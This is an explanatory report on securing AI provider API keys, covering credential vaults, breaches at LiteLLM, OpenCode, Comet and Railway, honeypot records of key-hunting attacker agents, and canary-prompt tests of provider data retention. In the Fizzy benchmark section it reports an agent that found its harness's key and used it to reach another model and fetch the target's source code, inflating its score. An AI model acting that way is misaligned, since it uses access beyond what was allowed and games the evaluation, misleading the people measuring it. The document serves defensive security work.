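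Narrower permissions reduce this danger. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a local broker program that lets an agent perform specific actions instead of giving it general use of a key. The broker checks each request against a fixed format, ties each permission to one session so that nobody can reuse it later, and keeps a log in which alterations are detectable. They built a prototype and drew up a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse. For the insurer, a suitable action would accept only a clause, a cause of damage from a list and a number of days, with no field for bank details. It would also stop the assistant from asking anything the developers had not foreseen.

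A vault also concentrates risk, because a break-in exposes all the insurer's keys. It has no control over a provider key that the insurer has given to an intermediary, which can normally read the key unless protected hardware holds it.

### Making a stolen key less useful

A company can also plan for leaks by limiting what a thief can do with a stolen key. A short-lived token does the same job as a key but expires, perhaps after 15 minutes, so a token found in last month's log is useless. Expiry does little against an automated attack, which can use a token within seconds. The software that requests new tokens also needs a longer-lasting credential, and an attacker who controls that software can keep requesting more.

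Workload identity replaces the stored key with a short-lived token. The cloud platform that runs the insurer's software gives the software a signed statement identifying it, and the software exchanges that statement for the token. Developers then have no key to paste into code or leave in a settings file. However, the provider has to accept such statements, and any code running inside the same program can usually request a token too. If the insurer's assistant can run code, the insurer has to run that code somewhere without access to the identity.

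Both methods establish which program is calling, but not which customer it is working for. If the assistant uses one powerful login for all customer files, someone logged in as one customer may be able to manipulate it into revealing another's file. In a token exchange, the assistant presents the customer's login token to an identity service and gets back a token that names both the customer and the assistant and works only for the policy system. If the policy system checks the customer's name in that token, it can refuse to open anyone else's file, whichever file the model requests. The customer's own file is still exposed, since the assistant has a valid reason to read it.

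Token exchange is more useful for the insurer's own systems than for the outside model, because the model's provider bills the insurer and usually has no account for the insurer's customer. Passing on the customer's identity would give the provider personal data it does not need.

Separate keys for each application limit the damage in a simpler way. If the insurer's website assistant, claims software and test system each have their own key, the insurer can cancel a stolen one without stopping the others, and an unexpected charge points to the application whose key was stolen. The thief can still do everything that application could. Separate keys also help little if they are stored in the same settings file.

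A spending limit caps the bill. Suppose the assistant normally costs $100 a day and the insurer sets the limit at $200. A thief who spends less than $100 a day may go unnoticed for weeks, while one who spends more will shut the assistant down for the rest of the day. The insurer therefore also needs an alarm for unusual use well below the limit. The limit can also take effect late if the provider adds up charges only every few minutes. It doesn't keep a thief from reading files or past conversations stored with the provider, if the key also opens those.

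### A vault tested by its makers

Kenney and four colleagues, all employees of Corvic AI, tested the company's own vault product, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the environment where the company's platform runs agents' code. Each experiment gave the code one named connection, either to GitHub or to FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They then tried to find the key or get it sent to the wrong place.

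They divided the experiments into 16 probes, each with a pass condition set in advance, and grouped them into seven control domains.

| Control domain | Probes | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Host-bound credential injection | 5 | Does the vault add the key only to requests for the connection's own address? |
| Process environment | 2 | Do environment variables contain the key? |
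| Filesystem mounts | 2 | Is the key in any of the usual files or folders for secrets? |
| Cross-origin non-disclosure | 2 | Do unrelated services receive the key? |
| Credential non-observability | 2 | Can the agent's code find the key in what it can read, such as the request it has prepared? |
| Cloud metadata isolation | 2 | Can the code get a credential from the cloud platform that runs it? |
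| Authorised connector function | 1 | Does a permitted call work? |

All 16 probes passed. The permitted call to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it held no key. None of the 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of the 12 files the researchers looked for existed. No key appeared in the responses from three public services that send back whatever they receive. A request to OpenAI correctly failed for lack of a login, even while the GitHub connection was active. Requests for cloud credentials from Google's and Amazon's platforms got no answer within six seconds, so the code could not have used workload identity to get around the vault.

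The permitted call to FRED failed because the vault was set to put the key in the request's header, where most services expect it, but FRED requires it in the web address. The failure does not count against the 16, since the researchers scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure. They report the failure as a sign that storing keys centrally does not ensure that anyone has configured them correctly.

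The failure also weakens the FRED half of the study. The researchers explain that such a test needs a permitted call that works as well as forbidden ones that fail, since otherwise a sandbox with no network connection would pass. The FRED experiment did have a connection, because the public services replied. But without a successful call, it doesn't prove that the vault could attach the FRED key to anything, and a vault that never attaches a key can't leak it. The GitHub experiment is stronger because it had both kinds of evidence.

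People who knew the product chose the 16 probes, so they were not a random sample of possible attacks, and the researchers say that no confidence interval would be meaningful. The sample is also small enough that, even if it had been random, 16 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. The researchers ran each test once, without heavy traffic, and searched for keys using common patterns, which could miss a key in an unusual format.

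Kenney and colleagues left many things untested, including redirects, in which a server tells the caller to try another address and the caller might send the key there too. They also did not test a hostile service at the approved address, the case that matters most to someone who distrusts an outside provider. They did not verify how the vault encrypts its keys, separates one customer from another or controls its own administrators. They tested what code could reach, but not how often a model under attack would misuse the connection. They call a test with an established prompt injection benchmark the most valuable next step.

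The company's researchers estimated how much the vault reduces the risk from eight threats, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a key pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4. Prompt injection through retrieved text falls only from 25 to 12, and a connection with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the company's own judgements, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because an assistant can still delete things with a key that the vault hides from it. The researchers therefore recommend separate identities for reading and writing, fixed rules applied to each request outside the model, and human approval for costly or irreversible actions.

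### An agent that spent its own key

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a September 2026 benchmark in which an agent used a key it had found. Agents had to add 20 features to Fizzy, a web application. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, completed 37% of the work at its maximum effort setting, for $15. That would have put it second, behind GPT-6 Astra at 53% and ahead of two Claude models at 32%.

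The agent found the key that its own software was already using to reach its model. It used the key to call a different model that could search the web, and through that model it got Fizzy's source code from GitHub. The published code may have contained finished versions of the features. The organisers' account does not describe a break-in or the theft of a stranger's key.

The organisers repeated the test with the key out of reach and tighter restrictions on the agent's environment. The model then scored 17% at maximum effort and 12% at its default setting, and the organisers published those scores. If each task had three attempts, as in the August round, the maximum-effort score fell from 22 of 60 to 10 of 60. The drop is too large to be chance alone, but the organisers changed two things at once, so it does not show how much of the earlier score depended on the key. They later released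 their testing software, and *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev, Petrov and Turner, 2026) describes how cheating models shaped its safeguards.

The organisers do not mention any planted instruction. The agent had a task, and the key was a shortcut to completing it. Defences that look for hostile text would have found nothing to block, and a company that trusts everyone who can write to its assistant could still have this problem. This case involves one model in one benchmark, so it does not show how often agents do this.

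Hiding the key behind a proxy would have stopped the agent from copying it, but perhaps not from making the same calls. The agent has to reach its own model, so the proxy must accept its requests. If the key was for an intermediary such as OpenRouter, as in the August round, a request for a different model would go to the same approved address and could also stay within the frequency and size limits in *Caging the Agents*. To block these calls, the proxy would have to read each request and reject any that named another model or switched on web search. Some intermediaries may let a customer restrict a key to one model, which would have the same effect without relying on the proxy.

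A spending limit might not have helped either. If the $15 includes the calls to the other model, the whole test cost far less than a company would normally allow. The greater risk for the insurer would be that an assistant free to pick any model could send the customer's details to a vendor whose terms nobody at the insurer had read. The insurer might not even be able to find out who that vendor was. In late August, Ruby on Rails (2026) tested a free model on OpenRouter that had no named maker.

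## Incident reports of stolen model keys

The agent in the Fizzy benchmark came across a key and used it as a shortcut, but throughout 2026 people also went looking for such keys. A stolen key lets a thief run expensive models at someone else's expense or sell the access. It can also help a company copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on huge numbers of another model's answers. In September Anthropic accused seven laboratories in China of distilling Claude. According to The Hacker News' *API Security*, a collection of news reports, such campaigns typically use networks of fake accounts created with stolen payment cards, logins and keys.

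The thieves in the cases below didn't need to break into a provider, because other companies and other software held copies of the keys.

### The backdoored LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that a company can run on its own machines to reach many vendors' models through one interface. An insurer that uses it becomes its own intermediary, and its gateway needs a key for every provider. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), by NetSPI, which sells security testing, reports that LiteLLM was downloaded 95 million times in a month.

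On 24 March 2026, attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which contained a program for stealing credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. That compromise seems to have let the attackers publish from a maintainer's account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. They uploaded both versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

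The malware searched each computer for environment variables, cloud logins, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. People could install the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because other AI software includes LiteLLM. If the insurer's developers had installed an agent framework that day, they might have lost the keys to their outside models without knowing that LiteLLM was on the machine.

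The attackers' own mistake exposed the malware, which might otherwise have collected keys for much longer. According to Integrity360, a security company, part of version 1.82.8 kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, which discovered the malware at 11:48 UTC. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI. The attackers then tried to suppress the warning. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion, and someone using a maintainer's account closed it as "not planned".

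LiteLLM says that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), repeats that figure. The figure is hard to reconcile with the other times, because the first version appeared at 10:39 and had been available for 69 minutes when FutureSearch found the malware. LiteLLM's advice to users is more cautious, and counts anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 without specifying a version as possibly affected. A company checking its own machines should use this longer period.

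The number of victims is unknown. NetSPI's figure implies about 88,000 downloads in an average 40 minutes, but many would have been of older versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, was unaffected because it specifies the exact version of each component. The quarantine prevented new thefts but couldn't recover the keys that the malware had already sent. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine. It also removed the malicious releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and brought in Google's Mandiant security team.

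LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with more isolation and stronger checks. Seven months later, LiteLLM was compromised again by a different route. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company had accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

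The malicious October release stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. One company's automated systems may download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to find out which AI models those logins gave access to. This is good evidence that the attacker specifically wanted model access.

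### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode, one of the coding agents that Fu and colleagues tested, has an optional hosted service called Console. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key there, and Console makes the calls, so members can use the models without seeing the key. Console hides the key from its users but does not protect it from someone who gets into the systems where OpenCode stores it.

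An intruder broke into OpenCode Console on the night of 16 October 2026 and may have obtained users' model keys, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). The intruder got in through an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The next morning OpenCode emailed the affected users, 1.4% of all Console users, and told them to revoke their keys with each provider. It did not say how many people that was, how many keys the old system held or how the intruder reached it. Users who had entered their keys only in OpenCode's program on their own computers were safe, because those keys never go to the company.

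OpenCode said only that the keys "may have been exposed", but users' posts suggest that thieves did use them. One person reported unauthorised charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, and another reported a loss of $1,700. Others reported charges of $400 on an Anthropic account and about €200 on a Google account. *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes users whose balances fell to zero and then triggered automatic top-ups. A prepaid balance limits a thief's spending only if automatic top-up is off. Nobody has audited these claims, but so many similar complaints within two days of the break-in are unlikely to be a coincidence.

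*OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) reports that some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode's notice. A provider is well placed to notice this kind of theft because the thief's calls go directly to its servers. It can also stop the theft without waiting for customers to read their email. According to 新智元, Anthropic's Lydia Hallie said the company had revoked every Claude key it suspected had leaked. Revoking a key also cuts off the owner's software, but otherwise the thief could keep spending.

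OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain the connection. Distillation would fit what Anthropic had said about stolen keys a month earlier. But a thief who resold access to the models would run up the same kind of bill, so the charges can't show whether the thief was distilling the models or reselling access.

### The Comet Opik intrusion

A company that uses a second model to check its assistant's answers may buy software to manage the checking, and that software also needs keys. Comet's Opik is one such product. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises Comet's disclosure and compares it with the changes Comet made to Opik's public code.

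Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used an inactive user account's key to enter a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. Comet says it has no evidence that the key leaked from its own systems. The account had no administrator rights and could not open customers' workspaces. But a flaw in Opik's provider settings let the intruder obtain 29 keys that Comet used for OpenAI and Anthropic.

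Comet has not described the exact method, but its fix suggests one. Opik's settings contain a provider's web address and its key, which is hidden on the screen once saved. It seems that someone could change the address without entering the key again, and Opik would then send the saved key to the new address, which might be a server the intruder controlled. Opik now requires the key again whenever the address changes and restricts which addresses it will contact. A note on the code change mentions this way of extracting a key.

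The tests of Corvic's vault checked that it sent a key only to the connection's own address. Comet's case shows why it also matters who can edit that address. The right to change provider settings gave the intruder more power than administrator rights would normally suggest, because it was enough to extract a key that nobody could read on screen.

Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. It revoked the keys, removed the inactive account from every workspace and started monitoring changes to provider settings. After reviewing its access logs, it concluded that the intruder had not reached any customer's data or provider keys.

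Companies that run Opik themselves may be more exposed to the same attack. A standard installation of the free version has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can edit the provider settings. Brinsa notes that upgrading adds the rule about re-entering the key, but that the restriction on addresses is still relaxed by default in these installations.

### What the cases have in common

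| | LiteLLM, March | OpenCode Console | Comet Opik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Publishing credentials, probably stolen through Trivy | An old system due for shutdown | The key to an inactive account, then a flaw in the provider settings |
| Keys within reach | All secrets on machines that installed the release | Provider keys of 1.4% of Console users | 29 of Comet's own keys |
| Reason the keys were there | The gateway used them to call providers | Console called providers for whole teams | Opik called models to score answers |
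| Early warning | The malware crashed a machine at FutureSearch | Providers' usage alerts to some users | A provider contacted Comet |
| Known use of the keys | Unknown | Charges of up to $1,700 that users reported | Unusual activity that a provider noticed |
| Response | PyPI quarantined the releases, users had to replace their secrets | Users and Anthropic revoked keys | Comet revoked the keys and repaired the flaw |

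Outsiders gave an early warning in all three cases, although OpenCode may also have noticed the intruder by itself. A company that stores keys for others therefore can't count on its own monitoring. These are only the cases that somebody noticed and made public, so they are good evidence of how thefts happen but can't be used to estimate how often. A thief who spends thousands of dollars overnight gets caught, while one who adds a few dollars a day to a large bill may never appear in an incident report. Firms may also keep quiet about a theft that harmed no customer, as Comet could perhaps have done.

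The sums are also uncertain, because users seeking refunds have a reason to count every doubtful charge and a company facing claims has a reason to confirm as little as possible.

### Why deleting a key does not disable it

A provider accepts any bearer key on its list of valid keys. When the insurer saves a key with an intermediary, an intruder can copy it from there. If the insurer deletes the key from the intermediary's settings, only the intermediary's copy disappears. The key is still on the provider's list, so the intruder's copy still works.

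A budget set with the intermediary doesn't limit the thief's spending either, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider and the intermediary counts only the requests that pass through it. The Hacker News gives the example of OpenCode Console, where a user could delete the key, see no further usage on the Console page and still receive a growing bill from OpenAI.

The insurer has to revoke a key with the company that checks it, which is OpenAI for a key to OpenAI's models. If the intermediary issued the key and pays the provider from its own account, the insurer can stop the thief by cancelling the key with the intermediary. A company that uses both kinds of key should record in advance which company checks each one, so that it can cancel a stolen key quickly.

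The insurer must then create a new key and update every program that used the old one. It should also check the provider's bills from before the reported breach date, because the intruder may have had access earlier. OpenCode, for example, did not say when the unauthorised access began.

Instructions to customers can fail to distinguish deleting a stored key from revoking it at the provider. Braintrust, which stores customers' provider keys, discovered a break-in to one of its Amazon cloud accounts on 4 May 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Braintrust advised customers to open its settings page, delete or revoke the existing keys, enter new ones and check the timestamps. A customer could follow those steps and leave the old key working at the provider. Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* quotes a better notice, which recommends that customers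 "rotate" their provider keys. Security staff know that this means replacing a key and revoking the old one, but other customers may not.

Specialists make the same mistake, as LiteLLM did with its master key. Leaked keys can also stay valid because nobody knows about the leak. In October 2026 the researcher Ben Zimmermann reported finding 26,400 still-valid credentials in public code on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting service, most of them for cloud and AI services.

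### Many vendors' keys in one place

Each outside model the insurer adds makes its gateway more valuable to a thief, because one break-in exposes every key, including those for the checking model and the fallback. The insurer then has to revoke all the keys at once, and it cannot use any outside model until it has installed new keys.

A service that stores keys for many companies repeats this on a larger scale. If 1,000 companies each keep their own keys, and each has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, then on average ten companies a year lose their keys, usually at different times. If all 1,000 use one service that also has a 1% chance of a theft exposing every key, the average is still ten a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 lose their keys on the same day.

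Shared storage can therefore raise or lower the insurer's own risk. A specialist service may protect keys better than the insurer can, which lowers the average loss. But an attacker will put far more effort into a target that holds 1,000 companies' keys, which raises the risk. Either way, a single successful break-in causes a much larger loss.

The largest loss with a published estimate occurred at Railway, a company that runs customers' apps and stores their secrets. In October 2026 an attacker decrypted stored settings in up to 1.85% of its customers' workspaces and searched them for AI provider keys. Encryption could not prevent this, because a service that supplies apps with working keys must be able to decrypt them. According to The Hacker News, Railway estimated the unauthorised charges at $740,000. It first told customers that it could not refund them, then promised in November to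 pay whatever the AI providers would not. Without such a promise, the key's owner has to dispute the bill with the provider.

The damage from the Braintrust break-in seems to have been smaller. The company confirmed one affected customer, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers. But Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the potential damage extended to every downstream customer's AI systems. He named Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe among the companies whose keys Braintrust probably stored.

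Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that three more companies had disclosed break-ins by early November, while hackers were collecting AI access tokens.

Running a gateway in-house avoids the shared target, but only if the company secures it. In February 2026 Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, and 294 accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. Of those 294, 191 had no administrator key set and would have accepted any key. Anyone with administrator access can read every provider key on the gateway. Wiz sells protection against such errors, but the test is simple and the result is credible.

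### What decoy servers record

Incident reports start when someone notices a loss, but decoy servers show what attackers do before then. Their operators make a computer look like a poorly protected system and record everything visitors try. Some decoys contain canaries, which are unique fake secrets that nobody has an honest reason to use, so any attempt to use one reveals a theft.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a small group of decoys with files that seemed to contain Amazon cloud credentials. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of them. Within ten seconds someone tried them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and asked for the cheapest model, presumably to find out whether they worked. Over six days the same operator took 53 credentials, using rented Google machines in several countries. The script also looked for files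 in which tools for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models keep their keys, and it disguised its requests as visits from well-known AI companies' web crawlers.

Ten seconds is too short for a person to react, so spending limits and narrow permissions have to be in place before a theft. Blocking the thief's address may not help. In one case, the attempt to use a credential came from a machine that had never contacted the decoys.

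In November 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team reported a more automated search, which its decoy network, MadPot, had recorded. Attackers' AI agents had been looking for provider keys in exposed installations of LiteLLM, One API and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. The agents' records listed ways into each product, such as default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and known flaws. Amazon had moderate confidence that the agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing.

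The records also describe agents using stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. If that is accurate, the search costs the attackers almost nothing once they have the first few keys. Amazon could not verify the outcomes the agents reported, and an agent can overstate its success or mistake a decoy's fake key for a real one. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* also notes that the evidence came from decoys and not from an investigation at a victim.

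Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, also reports from MadPot that attempted attacks on AI systems rose by about 800% in six months, to about nine times the earlier number, and that in one of them an AI agent attempted an intrusion almost alone in 12.7 minutes. Attempts probably did increase, but the number a decoy network records also depends on how many decoys it has and which products they imitate. Amazon sells cloud security, so it benefits from public concern about such attacks.

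Sekoia, a security monitoring company, also set up a decoy server for Flowise, another tool for building AI agents. One attacker stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse the agent. Wiz's decoys recorded attempts to steal credentials and run commands on LiteLLM servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

None of these records can be used to count victims. Decoys are designed to be easy to enter, so an attacker's success against one is weak evidence of how a properly secured gateway would hold up. hrbrmstr attributes all 53 thefts to one operator, so the number of thefts can't be used to count thieves either.

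Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar tools. In a separate case, Cloudflare's investigators saw ARTEX obtain access to a compromised token. Microsoft (2026) found attackers taking provider keys, the gateway's master key and database logins from the environment variables of LiteLLM gateways. The attackers' program tried several ways of sending the data out, in case the gateway's owner had blocked one. A firewall that lets the gateway contact only its approved providers and the insurer's own systems would block all of these routes, unless the attackers found a way to send the keys through one of the approved addresses.

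## Field measurements of providers and intermediaries

The insurer can stop the charges on a stolen key by revoking it, but it cannot take back a customer's question once someone else has a copy. The customer's privacy then depends on what each company in the chain has promised to do with the text and whether it keeps that promise. In 2026 researchers tested this by using commercial services as ordinary customers would and sending prompts designed to reveal who read them. Other researchers checked whether replies had been altered and whether they came from the model the customer was billed for.

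### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and replies after processing a request. The promise does not bind any other company that handles the request.

ZDR usually has exceptions. A provider may keep what the law requires, and features such as saved conversations cannot work without storage. The vaguest exception is for safety. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, describes the documentation of OpenRouter, the intermediary in the Rails benchmark. According to that documentation, a provider under ZDR stores nothing after processing except where a required safety process needs it. The documentation separately covers providers that keep prompts to prevent abuse, which they may do even if the customer has asked them not to train on the text. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models is this kind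 of retention.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the community news site anoni.net, explains how OpenRouter's customers can restrict which providers receive each request. If a customer sets "provider.zdr" to true, OpenRouter sends the request only to endpoints it lists as zero data retention (ZDR). An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. The "provider.data_collection" setting allows storage by default, and changing it to "deny" excludes providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them, which is less protection than many customers probably assume.

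These settings control where a request is sent but do not delete anything on the provider's machines. The protection therefore depends on the accuracy of OpenRouter's list, which is based largely on what providers say about themselves. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) reports that OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models at more than 80 providers. An insurer that marks its requests ZDR and lets OpenRouter pick the provider is thus relying on promises from companies it may never have heard of.

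### How the Dragos study worked

Dragos, which sells software and services for protecting industrial equipment, ran the largest test of these promises. Its team sent nearly two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the results. HD Moore is the company's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing computer defences.

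Each prompt contained its own canaries, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that logged every use. Dragos recorded which prompt carried which canary, so it could trace any later use to the exact request, model, router and privacy setting.

A login attempt with a canary credential has few innocent explanations. A visit to a canary link is weaker evidence of misuse, because a lot of ordinary software opens links.

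| Canary | What its use shows | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud key | Someone extracted the key and tried it | A security service that tests exposed keys to warn their owners |
| Password for a test server | Someone tried to log in | Almost none |
| Web address | A person or program opened the link | A safety scan, or a model with web access |
| Server name | Software looked up the name | A program that previews or checks links |

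Dragos also traced the routes that requests took, using two methods described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. In the first, requests included the address of an image on Dragos's servers, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. In the second, the researchers sent slightly faulty requests. When one company's server rejected such a request, the company in front of it wrapped the error message in its own, so the nested messages revealed the chain of companies. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify. These systems were not necessarily hostile, but a customer on one of those routes could not have known whom to ask about its data.

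### Thieves inside three providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three providers, which it has not named. None of the providers knew until the researchers told them. The earliest break-in was in mid-July.

In the largest break-in, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys, each used in only one prompt. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to create new logins to keep access. They also tried to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models, which is consistent with the market for stolen model access.

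Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. The provider has not confirmed this, but it is the simplest explanation. It would make ZDR irrelevant to the theft, because ZDR limits what a provider keeps after handling a request. At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR.

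One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers' systems at the same time, because secrets sent to both were found on the same rented server. That attacker later used ARTEX only to confirm that keys still worked.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the providers handled real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. Nobody has published an estimate of how many real requests were copied. If the insurer's question about the burst hose had passed through one of these providers in those periods, the attackers would have received whatever the insurer had chosen to forward.

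### Resellers who read the prompts

One marketplace for model access sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers there read requests without having to break in. They listed models at low prices, turned on request logging and waited for prompts that contained secrets. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand, then tried several of the Amazon keys from the same computer.

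A customer's prompts could reach this marketplace without the customer choosing it. One of those keys had gone through a different router, which was quietly forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace. A company that had checked that router's privacy terms would not have learned that a stranger in France could read its prompts. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding traffic there.

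Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Dragos* that, according to the researchers, some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A low price can therefore mean that a theft victim is paying the provider and that the seller already has a reason to hide what happens to the traffic.

### Links taken from ZDR requests

The most direct evidence about zero data retention (ZDR) comes from tests of an AI developer in China. Between July and October, its systems opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the marking made no visible difference. The same systems also opened links in prompts sent to American providers that resell the developer's models.

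Dragos did not name the developer, but Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) relays a Reuters report of 26 November that it was MiniMax. OpenRouter had already named the company in an email to customers. According to 송, that email described tests in which someone opened the links 40 to 130 hours after a request. A live safety filter would normally check a link at once, so the delay suggests that somebody had stored at least the link.

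The email also compares requests sent directly to MiniMax with requests sent through Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, three companies that had told OpenRouter they passed MiniMax requests on to MiniMax. The links were opened in the same pattern either way. When the researcher sent the same kind of test to other models at these companies, nobody opened the links, with one exception. This is good evidence that the cause lay with MiniMax and not with the resellers or OpenRouter.

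One link appeared in a workplace chat on Feishu, an app owned by ByteDance, 24 days after the request. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy. The readers may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint, but they could have found the full link only if the company had kept it.

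KBY Technologies and The Hacker News both treat the chat as proof that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt, which slightly overstates the evidence. A log containing only links would be enough to explain the chat. It would also explain why software on a different cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, since those have web addresses too.

Large American companies also opened links from prompts. One was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. This may have been routine, since search engines revisit pages, but it would be a problem for a customer whose prompt contained a private link to a claim file.

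### What canaries cannot detect

A canary credential reveals that someone has read it only if they try to use it. It would not detect a provider that stores every prompt, trains a model on them or lets its staff browse them. It would also miss a thief who wanted business plans or medical details and ignored the passwords. Experienced thieves know that some keys are bait and can avoid trying them.

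We can calculate how much a cautious thief lowers the chance of detection. If a thief tries a share *q* of the stolen keys, chosen at random, and the stolen prompts contain *n* canaries, then

chance that at least one canary goes off = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 200 canaries, a thief who tries one key in a hundred has about an 87% chance of triggering at least one. If the thief tries one in a thousand, the chance is about 18%. The late-October theft was easy to detect because the thief tried every key.

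When several companies handle a prompt, a single alarm isn't enough to identify which one leaked it. Researchers have to send similar prompts by different routes and compare the results. An address on a rented server also doesn't identify who was using the server.

The study also cannot supply an overall leak rate. It covered two million prompts, but estimating the risk depends mostly on the number of providers. The three break-ins it recorded are a minimum, because it would have missed a discreet theft at another provider.

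The insurer can plant its own canaries, as Dragos recommends, and treat any use of one as an incident. Fake cloud keys would work better than links, which a harmless safety scan could trigger. The insurer should put the keys in artificial test questions, because a fake key in a real question could confuse the outside model or make it refuse.

### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the 125 included endpoints from providers the researchers had flagged and others it removed as a precaution. One provider can have many endpoints, so 125 is not a count of companies that broke their promises. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and said that the tests had found no breach of its own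 systems.

OpenRouter did not name the removed providers, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that attackers broke into. A company that also buys directly from one of the three might not know that OpenRouter had found reason to drop it.

OpenRouter is now adapting the canary tests to run continuously, checking whether providers forward requests to others, and demanding evidence before it restores ZDR status. These changes are sensible because they replace providers' assurances with measurements. But the tests have the blind spots described above, and a provider that knows OpenRouter's methods could learn to avoid triggering them.

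MiniMax said in an explanation published on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, stored the addresses in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It has deleted the addresses and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign that prompts or replies had reached outsiders.

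An automatic link scanner would explain much of the evidence, including why so many links were opened and why nobody used the planted Amazon keys in the tests described in OpenRouter's email. It does not explain the chat on Feishu. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays Reuters, reports that MiniMax would not comment on the chat or on the attempts to download code. Those attempts came after the link scanning stopped on 22 October. Researchers also noticed unusual traffic connected with the links from the Moscow region, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them.

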